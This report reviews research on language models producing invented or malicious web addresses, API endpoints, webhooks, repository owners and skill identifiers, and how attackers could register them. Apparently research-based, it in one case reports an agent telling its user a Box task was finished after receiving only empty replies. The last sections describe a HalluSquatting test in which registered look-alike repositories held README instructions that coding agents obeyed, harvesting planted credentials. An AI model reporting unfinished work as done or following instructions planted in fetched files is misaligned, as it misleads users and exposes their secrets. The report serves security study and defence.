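*Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* (Rashid, 2025) describes a test by Netcraft, a company that finds fraudulent websites and has them taken down. Netcraft's researchers asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands in finance, retail, technology and utilities. They used plain questions that a customer who had lost a bookmark might ask, such as asking for the official website to be sure of being on the right one.

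Over several rounds, the models gave 131 different hostnames on 97 domains. Of those domains, 64 (66%) belonged to the right brand, 28 (29%) were unregistered, parked (registered but showing only a placeholder) or without active content, and 5 (5%) belonged to unrelated businesses.

The percentages are shares of distinct domains, not of answers, so they don't support Rashid's conclusion that more than one user in three could end up on a site that the brand does not own. Suppose someone asks about each of the 50 brands ten times, and the model gives the right domain nine times and a new wrong one the tenth. Half of the distinct domains are then wrong, although only one answer in ten is. The share of wrong answers could be well below 34%, or above it if the models kept repeating the same wrong domains. Rashid does not give the answer counts that would settle this.

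The 28 inactive domains are also a mixed group. A parked domain already has an owner, perhaps a speculator or the brand itself, so an attacker can't simply register it. Rashid does not say how many of the 28 were available to register.

He also reports that credit unions, regional banks and other smaller brands fared worse than global ones, which he attributes to their rarity in training data, but he gives no figures. In *Can LLMs Reason About Brand Ownership?*, Mashood and Nabeel (2026) asked four models for exactly 50 domains belonging to each of 36 brands that phishers often imitate, and checked the answers against registration records and other evidence of ownership. When the models answered from memory, their average accuracy ranged from 54% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 82% (Claude Sonnet 4.5). Several models scored 100% for Adobe and Amazon, which own many well-documented domains. The average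 was 32% for Fastly, which runs internet infrastructure and has few public domains.

Asking for exactly 50 domains makes a model more likely to pad its list, as the requests for package lists did in the 2024 experiment by Spracklen and colleagues. The effect is strongest for brands that own few domains. Some correct answers may also have failed the check, since companies such as Cloudflare hide their names in the registration records. The gap between large and small brands is probably real, but this test likely exaggerates it.

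### Two small models and 913 brands

The largest experiment on invented addresses is reported in *Phantom Squatting*, published on 30 June 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. It covers 913 brands in fields from finance and healthcare to gambling and government. A program first researched each brand's products, customer portals and developer resources. It then wrote about 750 questions per brand on these topics and discarded those that were too similar.

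Unit 42 designed its questions to produce errors by exploiting known weaknesses of language models, such as their tendency to accept false assumptions and to comply with requests that sound official. One published example asks for the billing portal of a postal service's online marketplace. The question presupposes that the portal exists, whether or not it does, like the requests about made-up packages in the study by Dasu and colleagues. This method is a sensible way to collect names that an attacker might find, but it can't show how often ordinary users receive them.

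The questions went to two small, cheap models, one released in April 2025 and the other in June 2025, which Unit 42 does not name. It ran them at temperatures of 0.1, 0.7 and 1.5 and collected every web address in the answers, ignoring any answer that gave no address or admitted ignorance. The result was about 2.1 million distinct addresses. Unit 42 sorted them as follows:

- 809,455 (37.28%) counted as non-existent.
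- 13,229 (0.61%) were on addresses that threat-detection systems already flagged as malicious, about two thirds of them for malware.
- 41,313 (1.90%) were "high risk", a group that includes parked domains, adult sites and pages with too little content to judge.

None of these figures is a rate per answer. Unit 42 describes its 685,339 questions as "prompts" in one place and as queries across several configurations in another. If each question went to both models at all three temperatures, there were about 4.1 million answers, but Unit 42 gives no total. It also left out answers in which a model declined to give an address, so declining does not improve a model's results.

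The malicious addresses belong to sites that already exist and that a detection system has flagged, so they are not inventions in the sense used for packages. A model may have learned them from its training text, and some may be legitimate sites that criminals had broken into. They show that a model can pass on a dangerous address without inventing it.

The share of non-existent addresses was 34.64% at a temperature of 0.1, 32.52% at 0.7 and 43.10% at 1.5. As with package names, the model still invented many addresses when a low temperature made its output more predictable.

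Unit 42 uses two measures to identify the invented domains that would be most valuable to an attacker. "Thermal hallucination persistence" is how consistently a model gives the same domain as the temperature changes. A domain that appears even at a temperature of 0.1 is close to the model's first choice, so ordinary users are more likely to see it. "Cross-model hallucination consensus" means that different models give the same invented domain for the same question.

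Both ideas have parallels in the package research, where Spracklen and colleagues repeated their questions and Churilov looked for names that all five of his models shared. Unit 42 gives no formula or threshold for either measure and does not say how many domains met them. It gives single examples, such as a domain that both models produced at all three temperatures, in 13 different addresses. According to Unit 42, which also watched for new registrations, criminals later registered some of the domains on its list. This shows that the method can pick out names criminals want, but not how many of the other domains are equally predictable.

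### How many of the addresses an attacker could register

The figure of 37.28% includes every kind of missing address. Unit 42 divides them by the part that the model made up.

| What the model made up | Share of the 809,455 | Who could create it |
|---|---|---|
| A path on a registered domain | 49.7% | The domain's owner |
| A subdomain of an existing domain | 39.5% | The domain's owner |
| The whole domain | 10.8% | Anyone who rents it |

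By this count, an outsider could not use about nine in ten of the missing addresses, except any on shared platforms. Wholly invented domains account for about 87,630 addresses, or 4% of all the addresses the models produced. That still leaves many openings, but the 4% is roughly a ninth of the headline rate.

The path figure is also odd because Unit 42 says it looked up each address in DNS, which checks only the hostname and can't reveal a missing page. It must have used some further test for paths, which it does not describe. If it just requested each address, some real ones would have looked missing, because servers often return an error for pages that require a login and for API endpoints that expect a particular kind of request.

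The claim that the 809,455 addresses reduce to "approximately 250,000" unregistered domains is harder to explain. Unit 42 says that it extracted the parent domain of each address and kept the unregistered ones. But if paths and subdomains sit on existing domains, as Unit 42 defines them, their parent domains are already registered. Only the 87,630 addresses in the last row could then yield unregistered domains, and they would yield fewer than 87,630 because several addresses often share a domain. The published figure is nearly three times that maximum.

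Unit 42 does not explain the difference, which has at least two possible causes. It may have counted hostnames instead of registered domains. About 407,000 of the missing addresses have an invented subdomain or domain, and these could easily reduce to 250,000 distinct hostnames, most of which an outsider could not claim. Or the program may have sorted addresses by their form without checking whether the underlying domain existed. The published examples fit the second explanation, because they include subdomains such as "admin" and "billing" on a domain that was unregistered at the time. In that case the 250,000 could be right and the 10.8% much too low. The number of registrable domains is therefore uncertain by a factor of about three, even before allowing for domains that have an owner but no DNS entry.

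Which model looks worse also depends on what is counted. The April model had the higher share of non-existent addresses, at 44.6% against the June model's 27.5%. But more than half of the April model's missing addresses had only the path wrong, whereas 20.0% of the June model's had wholly invented domains. Multiplying the shares gives invented domains in 5.5% of all the June model's addresses and about 3% of the April model's. If Unit 42's categories are sound, the June model gave attackers more domains to register, despite its lower overall rate of non-existent addresses.

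Both security companies sell protection against the problem they describe, Netcraft through takedowns and Palo Alto Networks through filters for domains and web addresses. That is a reason to prefer their counts to their summaries, but not to reject their data. Unit 42 published enough detail for a reader to find the inconsistency.

### Invented links in citations

Academic researchers have mostly studied the links that models cite as sources. In these studies, the model usually has a search tool, and the questions are realistic.

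In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) examined just over 23,000 links in the answers that ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic gave to 100 research questions. Eight were models with web search, dating from 2024 and 2025, and two were deep research agents, which search repeatedly and write a long report. If a link failed to load, the researchers looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. They classed a dead link as stale if it had an archived copy and as invented if it did not.

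The share of links counted as invented ranged from 3.0% to 13.3% across the systems. The two deep research agents together had a rate of 10.7%, against 4.8% for the eight search models, and Rao and colleagues suggest that repeated rounds of searching and writing may compound errors. But this comparison depends heavily on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agent, which had a rate of 13.3% and supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' links. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than six of the eight search models. Most of its dead links were stale, which suggests that it had found real pages that later disappeared. None of the dead links from four of OpenAI's search models had an archived copy, as one would expect if the models had written those addresses from memory.

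In a second test of 168,021 links from GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of dead links of either kind also varied by subject, from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it reached 17.4% in healthcare.

Rao and colleagues treat their rates of invented addresses as a lower bound. However, the archive is incomplete, so a real page that vanished before anyone archived it counts as invented, which raises the rate.

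*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) helps to show how large that error might be. The researchers collected 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They also sent 1,000 of the users' opening questions to newer models: GPT-5.3-chat, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok-4.3 and DeepSeek-v4-flash. They classified links much as Rao and colleagues did, except that they counted a page as missing only if the server explicitly reported it missing, not if the connection failed.

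In the donated ChatGPT conversations, the method classified 2.00% of the 159,580 cited links from search results as invented. These pages almost certainly once existed, because a search engine had returned them, so most of that 2.00% is probably error caused by real pages that vanished without an archived copy. Of the 8,930 links that ChatGPT added without finding them in its search results, the method classified 0.97% as invented. On this evidence, ChatGPT's rate of real invention in answers that used search was too low for the method to detect.

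In the repeated questions, which gave pages less time to disappear, the rate for links from search results was 0.19% for GPT-5.3-chat, 1.78% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.11% for Grok-4.3. These rates are well below those of Rao and colleagues, partly because of the narrower definition of a missing page. The two studies also used different questions, so comparing them can't show how much the models improved.

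Even these small rates overstate the opportunity for an attacker, because they include missing pages on the sites of newspapers, journals and government offices, where outsiders cannot publish.

A working link may lead to a page that doesn't support the statement it is cited for. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models act as research agents with web search and checked each cited page. For 12 of the models, at least 94% of links worked. The share of statements that the cited page supported was far lower, ranging from 24% to 77%. All of GPT-5.4's links worked, but the cited pages supported only 47.7% of its statements. When the researchers raised the limit on its tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported statements fell from 79% to 17%, though nearly all its links still worked.

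*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) found the same pattern in biomedical agents with access to ten research databases. Only 0.7% of the agents' 4,863 citations failed to lead to a record. Of the rest, 15.9% led to a paper that did not support the statement, as judged by a language model; a second judge put the figure at 10.6%. In one case, the number cited for a claim about a COVID-19 vaccine belonged to an eye-research paper.

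The 0.7% understates the errors because it misses made-up record numbers that happen to match a real paper. PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, numbers its records in sequence, so a made-up number will usually belong to some paper. Counts of nonexistent package names have the same gap on a crowded registry, where an invented name may match a real package.

### Whether web search reduces the errors

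Models without search do much worse at giving sources. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) covers models that had to cite papers from memory. Depending on the model, 10.2% to 98.4% of answers contained a reference to a paper that was not in the indexes. For the five models first released in 2026, the combined figure was 35.3%. These figures are shares of answers and concern papers, so they are not directly comparable with the rates for links, but the gap is too wide for the different units to explain all of it.

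Search helps mainly because a model can copy an address instead of composing one. Amani and colleagues found that roughly 95% or more of cited links came from the search results. They also repeated questions with search switched off, but they compared the quality of the answers, not the links, so their study does not isolate the effect of search on invented addresses.

Mashood and Nabeel come closer to a direct comparison for domains. They gave the four models a search tool and asked again for each brand's 50 domains. Only Gemini 3.5 Flash improved, from 77% to 80% correct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 82% to 58%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 74% to 5%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the search tool had timed out for most brands, and the model filled its lists with plausible domains that did not exist. When the tool did return results, as it did for Google, the model got 78% right. This was largely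 a test of an unreliable search tool, but tools in real products also fail, and here the model did far worse with a failed search than with no search tool.

Training may contribute to this. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared mathematical answers from DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen models released in 2025 with those from their 2026 successors, all without internet access. The newer models cited many more sources, and the number of invented references per answer rose in every comparison. The paper suggests, without testing the idea, that companies now train models with search tools and reward them for citing what they find, so a model may keep citing when it has no search tool and make up what it would normally have looked up.

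Models that can search do not always do so. Given the same 1,000 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched for 825 and GPT-5.3-chat for only 140. Amani and colleagues gave some OpenAI models each other's instructions about when to search. This changed how often they searched, but the choice of model had a larger effect. They counted links only in answers that used search, so their low rates do not cover the 860 questions that GPT-5.3-chat answered without searching.

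Search also exposes the model to pages that attackers have written. Rashid describes asking Perplexity, an AI search engine, for the Wells Fargo login page. The first link in its answer led to a convincing imitation of the bank's site on Google Sites, and the real site appeared further down. The model had not invented the address, so a check that the page existed would have passed. A check of who owned the registered domain would also have passed, because the owner was Google.

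## Tests of generated API calls and webhooks

Someone who opens the wrong login page may notice something odd before typing a password, but a program sends its API key and data with the first request. The harm depends mostly on which part of the address is wrong.

### What an API call sends

Suppose a small firm uses an invoicing service at `example.com`, and its own program creates invoices through the service's API. (The domains in these examples are reserved for documentation and testing, so no outsider can register them.) To create one invoice, the program sends this:

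```
POST /v1/invoices HTTP/1.1
Host: api.example.com
Authorization: Bearer SECRET_KEY
Content-Type: application/json

{"customer": "Ana Silva", "email": "ana@example.net", "amount": 120}
```

`POST` is the method for creating a record on the server, while `GET` reads one and `DELETE` removes one. The path is `/v1/invoices`, and the host is `api.example.com`. The third line carries the firm's secret key. The last line holds the parameters, here the details of the invoice. Parameters can also go in the path, in the header lines or after a question mark at the end of the address.

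A service usually publishes a specification that lists every valid combination of method, path and parameters, often in a standard format called OpenAPI. GitHub's specification covers more than 500 endpoints, and a model without access to it has to reproduce the right one exactly.

A model asked to write this call can get the address wrong in three ways:

| Error | Address in the code | Who receives the key and customer details | What the program gets back |
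|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong path | `https://api.example.com/v1/invoice/create` | The invoicing service | Usually a "not found" error |
| Wrong service | `https://api.example.org/v1/invoices` | Another real company | An error or a plausible answer |
| Wrong host | `https://api.example-invoices.test/v1/invoices` | Whoever has registered the domain | Whatever the owner chooses |

If a generated call has the wrong path, the API key still goes only to the company that issued it. The program fails, and the developer looks for the mistake. But if the wrong path or method happens to be valid, the service will carry out the request because the key is genuine, even if the request deletes a customer's record.

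The company at `example.org` may be honest, and it will probably reject a key it did not issue. But the key and Ana Silva's details may now be in its logs, so the firm should replace the key. Some services need no key and ignore any they receive. A program that requests exchange rates from one of these, for example, will work normally but use figures from a source nobody chose.

In the last case, the program sends nothing while the domain is unregistered. An attacker who registers it can use the key to read or create invoices. The attacker's server could also forward the request to the real service and return its answer, so the program would work and nobody would have a reason to look for a fault.

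### Invented endpoints in generated code

The most detailed test of generated web API calls is *Benchmarking Web API Integration Code Generation* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2025). It has 395 tasks, one for each endpoint in the specifications it uses for Asana (a project-management tool), Google Calendar, Google Sheets and Slack. Each task describes an operation, such as creating a calendar with a given name and time zone, and the model has to complete a line of JavaScript that performs it, without access to documentation. A test environment runs the code, intercepts the request before it leaves the machine, and compares it with the correct request and the specification.

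The test covered 21 open models and two OpenAI models, all from 2024 or earlier, so the results are out of date. Among the open models that produced working code, between 14% and 39% of the web addresses were not in the specification, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. Even when given the correct address, the open models added parameters that the endpoint does not accept, at rates between 6% and 31%. GPT-4o solved 60% of the tasks completely, and the best open model solved 30%.

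This test counts an address as invented if the specification does not list it, whether the host or the path is wrong, and the published rates do not separate the two. Slack and Google Calendar are so well known that the models probably got the host right in most cases and made up the path, which is the least harmful of the three errors. The share of GPT-4o's calls that would have sent a key to a stranger is therefore likely to be much lower than 9%, but the test does not measure it.

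GPT-4o wrote the correct address 78% of the time. Another 9% of its addresses did not exist, so the remaining 13% were valid under the specification but wrong for the task. Those calls would not return a "not found" error, and some could change the wrong records.

The tasks were synthetic, so the same group added 28 from real JavaScript files on GitHub, covering 11 services. Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, report that open models invented an endpoint in 29% of these tasks on average, compared with 31% of the synthetic ones. The models were completely right in 47% of the real tasks and 13% of the synthetic ones, probably because real projects mostly use the popular parts of popular services. Both averages leave out models that could not complete the code at all, and 28 tasks are too few for a precise rate.

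### Rarely used interfaces and the effect of documentation

Models write valid API calls much more often when those calls are common in public code. Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, wrote 622 Python tasks for the cloud services of Amazon and Microsoft. They counted how often each call occurred in a large collection of public code and checked whether the model's version had a real name and acceptable arguments. GPT-4o's attempts were valid 93.66% of the time for calls that occurred more than 100 times, and 38.58% of the time for calls that occurred ten times or fewer.

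These tasks used the companies' own software libraries, which already contain the service's address. If a model calls a function that such a library doesn't have, the program normally stops before it sends anything. That makes an official library safer than a hand-written web address, provided the library is the right package.

Supplying documentation helps if it is relevant. When Jain and colleagues gave a small open model the correct description and specification for every task, its share of valid calls rose from 41.80% to 87.14%. They then used a search deliberately designed to find the right page only half the time. GPT-4o improved from 38.58% to 47.94% on rare calls but fell from 93.66% to 54.63% on common ones, apparently because irrelevant pages led it away from calls it would otherwise have got right. It did best when the researchers supplied documentation only if its first answer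 named an unknown function or if it had assigned that name a low probability, getting 55.43% of rare calls and 94.15% of common ones right.

Maninger and colleagues also found mixed results in their 2026 experiments. When the request included descriptions of five likely endpoints, open models invented 82% fewer endpoints on the synthetic tasks but only 10% fewer on the real ones. The models also tended to use every parameter they were shown, including ones the task did not need. In another condition, the researchers let the models write only what the specification allowed, which eliminated invented endpoints by design. Even so, the models got only 28% of the synthetic tasks completely right on average.

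A model may also ignore information it has just been given. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, tested 11 mostly older models on 270 recent changes to Python libraries. These functions run on the user's own computer and are not web APIs, but the problem of outdated memory is the same. When the models saw only a short note about a change, 42.55% of the programs that attempted to use the new version ran. Full documentation raised this to 66.36%. In many of the failures, the model kept using the old function or left out the new one.

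### Agents that can try an endpoint and read the reply

Newer models do better when they can experiment. In *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) gave nine models 224 office tasks on copies of Slack, Google Calendar, the file-storage service Box and the project tracker Linear. The models, which included DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote and ran their own commands as agents. In one condition they received only the service's name and base address and had to find the endpoints by trying them. Even then, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 88.1 out of 100, while the weakest model, Llama 4 Scout, scored 38.0.

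In July 2025, after the training data of most of the models had ended, Box introduced endpoints for organising files into "hubs". This allowed a test of how much the models relied on memory. Documentation raised the average score by 19.0 points on hub tasks and by only 3.4 on other Box tasks. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 31.9 points on hub tasks and lost slightly on the others. Even a model that knows the established parts of an API well may therefore need documentation for the new ones.

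The experiment also shows that users do not always learn of an error. Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to organise files in a hub and was given no documentation. It tried an older Box feature, received empty replies and reported that it had finished. A developer who ran the same code by hand would probably have seen that nothing had happened. The test could not measure how often an agent picks a wrong host, because the researchers supplied each service's address and routed all traffic to their own copies of the services.

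Agents can also invent the names of tools, the functions that their operator has made available to them. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) counts calls to nonexistent tools by ten models. The models made 34 such calls when they wrote their requests freely and 3, all from two small open models, when the interface restricted them to a fixed list. An invented tool name is usually less dangerous than an invented web address because it refers to something inside the agent's own software, so the request doesn't go to an outsider.

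### Malicious endpoints that already exist

A model's answer can include a criminal's endpoint that the model did not invent, as with the malicious web addresses that Unit 42 collected. Scammers publish documentation for fake services, and the addresses in it may end up in a model's training text.

In *Scam2Prompt*, Chen, Saba and colleagues (2025) looked for malicious web addresses in generated code. They collected 28,570 pages that were still online and readable from two databases of known scam sites, then used language models to turn the text of each page into ordinary-sounding programming requests, about 265,000 in all. Four models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek V3) wrote code for each request, and three detection services checked every web address in the code. On average, 4.24% of the programs contained an address that at least one service flagged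 as malicious.

A typical developer would not see this rate, because the researchers had told the models that wrote the requests to aim at a particular scam page and use several of its keywords. Some requests named the scam site, including 1,991 of the 3,150 for which all four models produced a malicious address. In those cases, a model could copy the address from the request.

Chen and colleagues gave seven models released in 2025 a set of 1,377 requests on which all four of the first models had failed. The share of requests that led to malicious code ranged from 12.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 47.3% for DeepSeek V3.1, with GPT-5 at 22.0% and Claude Sonnet 4 at 34.3%. The researchers describe this as a stress test and warn against reading it as an estimate for everyday use. Gemini's figure is low largely because a content filter blocked 40% of the requests. Of the answers it completed, 22.3%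 were malicious, close to GPT-5's 24.7%.

GPT-5 still produced a malicious address for 213 (21%) of the 1,035 requests that mentioned no scam site, and DeepSeek V3.1 did so for 505 (49%).

The output of all four original models included 2,029 of the same malicious domains, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the companies collected the same contaminated web pages. Some of this overlap must come from models copying domains in the requests. A little more may be coincidence, since a model can make up a domain that a scammer has also thought of. The models had only 1,119 complete addresses in common, which suggests that they often reproduced a scammer's domain from their training data but made up the path, which the scammer controls anyway.

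### The Solana API case

In November 2024 a cryptocurrency trader who posts as r_ocky.eth reported losing about $2,500 after running code from ChatGPT. He had asked for a program to buy tokens on pump.fun, a trading site on the Solana blockchain. Chen and colleagues reconstructed the events from the conversation, which he made public.

ChatGPT's first program was for a different blockchain. Its second used a legitimate Solana library. The trader then specified that the program had to buy from pump.fun, which offered no official interface for this, and ChatGPT supplied code that called a third-party API. The code sent his wallet's private key in the body of the request. It also contained errors, which he fixed over several rounds with ChatGPT's help. The wallet was empty within 30 minutes of his running the finished program.

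Whoever holds a wallet's private key can spend everything in it. A legitimate service never needs the key, because the user's own computer signs each transaction and sends only the signature. The request for the key was therefore a clear warning, though a beginner could easily miss it. heise online's *ChatGPT* quotes the trader as blaming haste, and he had also used his main wallet. According to ChainCatcher, he traced the money to an address that had collected more than $100,000, so he suspected there were other victims.

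Reports disagree about where ChatGPT found the API. Chen and colleagues use the case to introduce their study of contaminated training data, and note that the scammers had spread their documentation across GitHub, Stack Exchange, Medium and the API platform Postman. An editor's note in CryptoSlate's *Blockchain security firm warns of AI code poisoning risk* cites the list of sources in the trader's screenshot as evidence that the address came from a live web search. The search explanation fits the dates better. If ChatGPT was running GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, it could have learned the address in training only if the scammers had already been promoting it more than a year before the theft.

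Under either explanation, the address already existed. The model recommended a service that criminals had built to be found, much as Perplexity recommended the fake Wells Fargo page.

### Webhooks

A webhook reverses the direction of an ordinary API call, since here the service contacts the firm. If the firm in the earlier example enters `https://hooks.example.com/paid` in its invoicing settings, each payment triggers a message like this:

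```
POST /paid HTTP/1.1
Host: hooks.example.com
Content-Type: application/json

{"event": "invoice.paid", "customer": "Ana Silva", "amount": 120}
```

If only the path of a webhook address is wrong, the firm's server rejects the notices and the customer's details stay within the firm. If the host is wrong and belongs to an attacker, the notices go to the attacker's server. If that server confirms receipt, the service records each delivery as successful.

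A firm setting up a webhook normally enters the address of its own server, so it doesn't need to ask a model for it. A model is more likely to invent an address when the webhook connects two outside services, because the address then belongs to a third party. Unit 42 describes such a scenario, in which a developer asks an assistant how to set up notifications about software deployments. The assistant suggests an address at a plausible notification service that doesn't exist, and an attacker who has registered the domain receives the build records and perhaps passwords or keys.

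Unit 42 offers this as a hypothetical example and gives no separate figure for webhooks among the 2.1 million addresses it collected. There seems to be no published measurement of how often models invent webhook addresses, and no confirmed theft through one. The danger is probably limited because many services give each customer a unique webhook address containing a long random string. A model cannot guess this address, and the customer has to copy it from the service's settings page.

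## Attack experiments on AI agents that fetch code themselves

Someone who copies an install command from a chat window can check it before running it. An agent with a terminal writes and runs the command itself, and depending on its settings it may not ask first. Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, argue that the pause before a person runs a command has been an accidental safeguard, because it gives developers a chance to notice an odd package name or an unfamiliar server. They did not test human developers, so the paper does not show how often the pause helps.

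An agent also reads what it has fetched. If a person downloads the wrong project, the files do nothing until someone runs them, but an agent will often open the README, the text file that introduces a project, to find out what to do next. If that file contains instructions, the agent may follow them as though its user had given them, which security researchers call prompt injection. Someone who registers an invented name can therefore attack with instructions in plain English and may not need any malicious code.

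*‘HalluSquatting’ Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (Kovacs, July 2026) reports on an attack that combines these weaknesses. Researchers worked out which wrong names agents would use for popular code, registered some of them and tested what agents did with the files they found there. They argue that an attacker could use this method to assemble a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one person's control, but they did not build one.

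### Repositories requested by name alone

A GitHub address includes both the project's name and its owner's, but people often know only the project's name. If a user asks for a repository by that name alone, the model has to supply the owner. The HalluSquatting researchers tested this with 15 repositories, ten that were new and popular in 2025 and five famous ones from before 2019. They asked six models for the command to clone each repository, or copy it to the user's computer. The six were Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The models had no search tool, and each received every request 100 times.

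The models got the owner wrong in 92.4% of requests for the new repositories and 0.9% of requests for the old ones. In 53 of the 60 pairings of a model with a new repository, the model never gave the right owner. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest error rate on the new repositories, 72.3%, because it always named two of the ten owners correctly and usually named one more.

Much of this contrast comes from the choice of repositories. The models were right only about repositories that had appeared before their training data ended, and for the others they could only guess or decline. The 92.4% therefore doesn't estimate how often a model gets the owner of a typical repository wrong. The more informative result is that the models hardly ever declined. Only 0.2% of the answers contained no readable address, and about 2% had an obvious placeholder such as "username" in place of the owner. Asking a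 model to print a command doesn't invite a refusal, but it is an ordinary request. Many people also want agents to fetch new and popular projects, which an attacker can find on GitHub's public list of trending repositories.

An attacker could not have used most of the wrong answers. But in 27% of the answers about new repositories, the owner did not exist on GitHub, so an attacker could have registered the address. This share ranged from 2.8% to 58% across repositories. Most of the other wrong answers named a real account with no connection to the project. A user who ran such a command would get a "not found" error or a stranger's project of the same name.

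The easiest wrong answers to exploit used the repository's own name as the owner, so that a project called `example` became `example/example`. An attacker can predict such an address without prompting a model. The two GPT models made this mistake in nearly half of their answers and the Claude models in 10% to 16%. For five of the ten new repositories, the most frequent answer across all six models was an address that an outsider could register, and it made up 23% to 35% of the answers. The models gave 1,616 distinct addresses in all, but only 18 were both registrable and given by at least two models. As with the package names that Churilov collected, a short list of shared names accounts for much of the risk.

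### Whether the agent searches first

Coding agents can usually search the web, and the researchers recorded whether the agents did so before writing the clone command. The researchers ran 1,500 requests for five new repositories in the command-line version of Cursor, a popular coding tool, using three models and varied wording. The agents produced an address in 1,381 runs.

When the agents searched the web first, 877 of the 939 addresses they produced (93.4%) were correct, compared with 4 of 442 (0.9%) when they did not search. They skipped the search in 32% of the runs that produced an address.

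The researchers did not decide which runs would include a search, so runs with and without one may differ in other ways. But a model that has never seen a repository can learn its owner only by looking it up, which explains the gap well enough. The 99.1% figure applies to repositories too new for the models to know, while for famous old ones the models were nearly always right from memory.

How often an agent searched depended on its model, even in the same application with the same search tool. When the researchers asked Cursor to clone the ten new repositories, four models from Google and OpenAI searched in 59% to 99% of runs and were wrong in 1.5% to 8%. Claude Opus 4.5 made no mistakes in 155 runs that produced an address. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched in 31% of runs, and its addresses were always right when it searched and always wrong when it didn't. Its average error rate was 71.5%.

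The wording of the request also mattered, and its effect varied by model. The table gives averages over five new repositories, with 100 runs for each model and wording.

| Request | Gemini 3 Flash searched | Gemini 3 Flash wrong | Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched | Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "clone" and the name | 99% | 12% | 21% | 79% |
| "I need to clone" and the name | 95% | 13% | 53% | 49% |
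| "print a shell command to clone" and the name | 2% | 98% | 49% | 50% |

GPT-5.2 followed the same pattern as Gemini. A developer would be unlikely to predict that asking for a command instead of an action would make one model almost stop searching and another search more often. Asking what the clone command was worked better, and it made all three models search every time on the repository the researchers studied most closely.

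Even that question failed about half the time on one repository, because other projects share its name and a search could not show which one the user meant. A careful person would have asked the user. The researchers counted only one project as correct, so some of the answers they marked wrong may be reasonable readings of a vague request.

The researchers call the application the critical variable, partly because Google's Gemini CLI did much worse than Cursor. On the ten new repositories, Gemini CLI searched in only about 15% of runs. It gave the right address in 10.6% of runs, an address with an owner name that someone could register in 26%, another wrong address in about 21%, and no address in the rest. But Gemini CLI ran Gemini 2.5 Flash and Cursor ran newer models, so the model may explain some of the difference. Better evidence comes from two versions of Cursor running the same model,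 Gemini 3 Flash. The January 2026 version rarely searched and got the owner wrong in 65% to 75% of runs. When told to clone the same repository, the April version searched in 95% of runs and was wrong in 5.6%. When asked to print the command, it was still wrong in 90%.

An update to the application greatly reduced the error for one kind of request within three months. Any rate from these experiments may therefore be out of date, and the current rate could be higher or lower.

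### From a wrong address to a hijacked agent

To test the complete attack, the researchers picked a repository with about 24,600 GitHub stars, a measure of popularity. They registered the owner name that the models had invented most often and put a working copy of the real project under it. They then asked six coding tools to clone the project 20 times each. The tools were Cursor's editor and its command-line version, Gemini CLI, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot Chat and Cline. Each tool fetched the researchers' copy in 20% to 65% of its runs.

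This was a favourable target for an attacker. In the researchers' earlier tests, that single wrong address had made up 57% of the answers from models without tools and 51% of those in Cursor. For the ten new repositories in the main experiment, all the owner names an attacker could register made up only 27% of answers combined. The results also don't show reliably which tool is safest, because with only 20 runs, an observed rate of 20% is consistent with a true rate of about 8% to 42%.

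The researchers also tested whether the agents would act on instructions hidden in the project's files. Some of the instructions were crude orders addressed to AI agents. Others looked like normal documentation and recommended a setup check that collected fake passwords and keys the researchers had planted. Gemini CLI and Cline sometimes read the README on their own and carried out the harmful step without another message from the user. Cursor, Windsurf and Copilot Chat first needed an innocent follow-up question, such as how to run the project. Both kinds of instruction worked in several tools, and no tool refused because of what the files contained. In one run, an agent fixed an error in the researchers' script and ran it again.

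### Skills in a marketplace

A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent uses for a particular task. OpenClaw, a personal assistant that people run on their own machines and connect to messaging apps, installs skills from a public marketplace called ClawHub, which listed more than 56,000 of them at the time. Each skill has a display name and a separate identifier for the install command. Users normally ask for a skill by its display name, so the assistant has to work out the identifier.

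Assistants often dropped a word that looked like filler, requesting `example` instead of `skill-example`. When a skill's display name and identifier were quite different, assistants built an identifier from the display name, and often nobody had registered it. The researchers tested 14 skills ten times each in OpenClaw with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In 127 of the 140 runs (90.7%), the assistant chose an identifier that an attacker could have claimed. It chose the right one in the other 13.

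The researchers chose most of these skills because their names were likely to cause such mistakes, so the 90.7% rate does not apply to ClawHub as a whole. But the group included the marketplace's second most downloaded skill, which four models running in OpenClaw failed to install correctly in any of 40 attempts. In 38 of those attempts, the models used the same wrong identifier.

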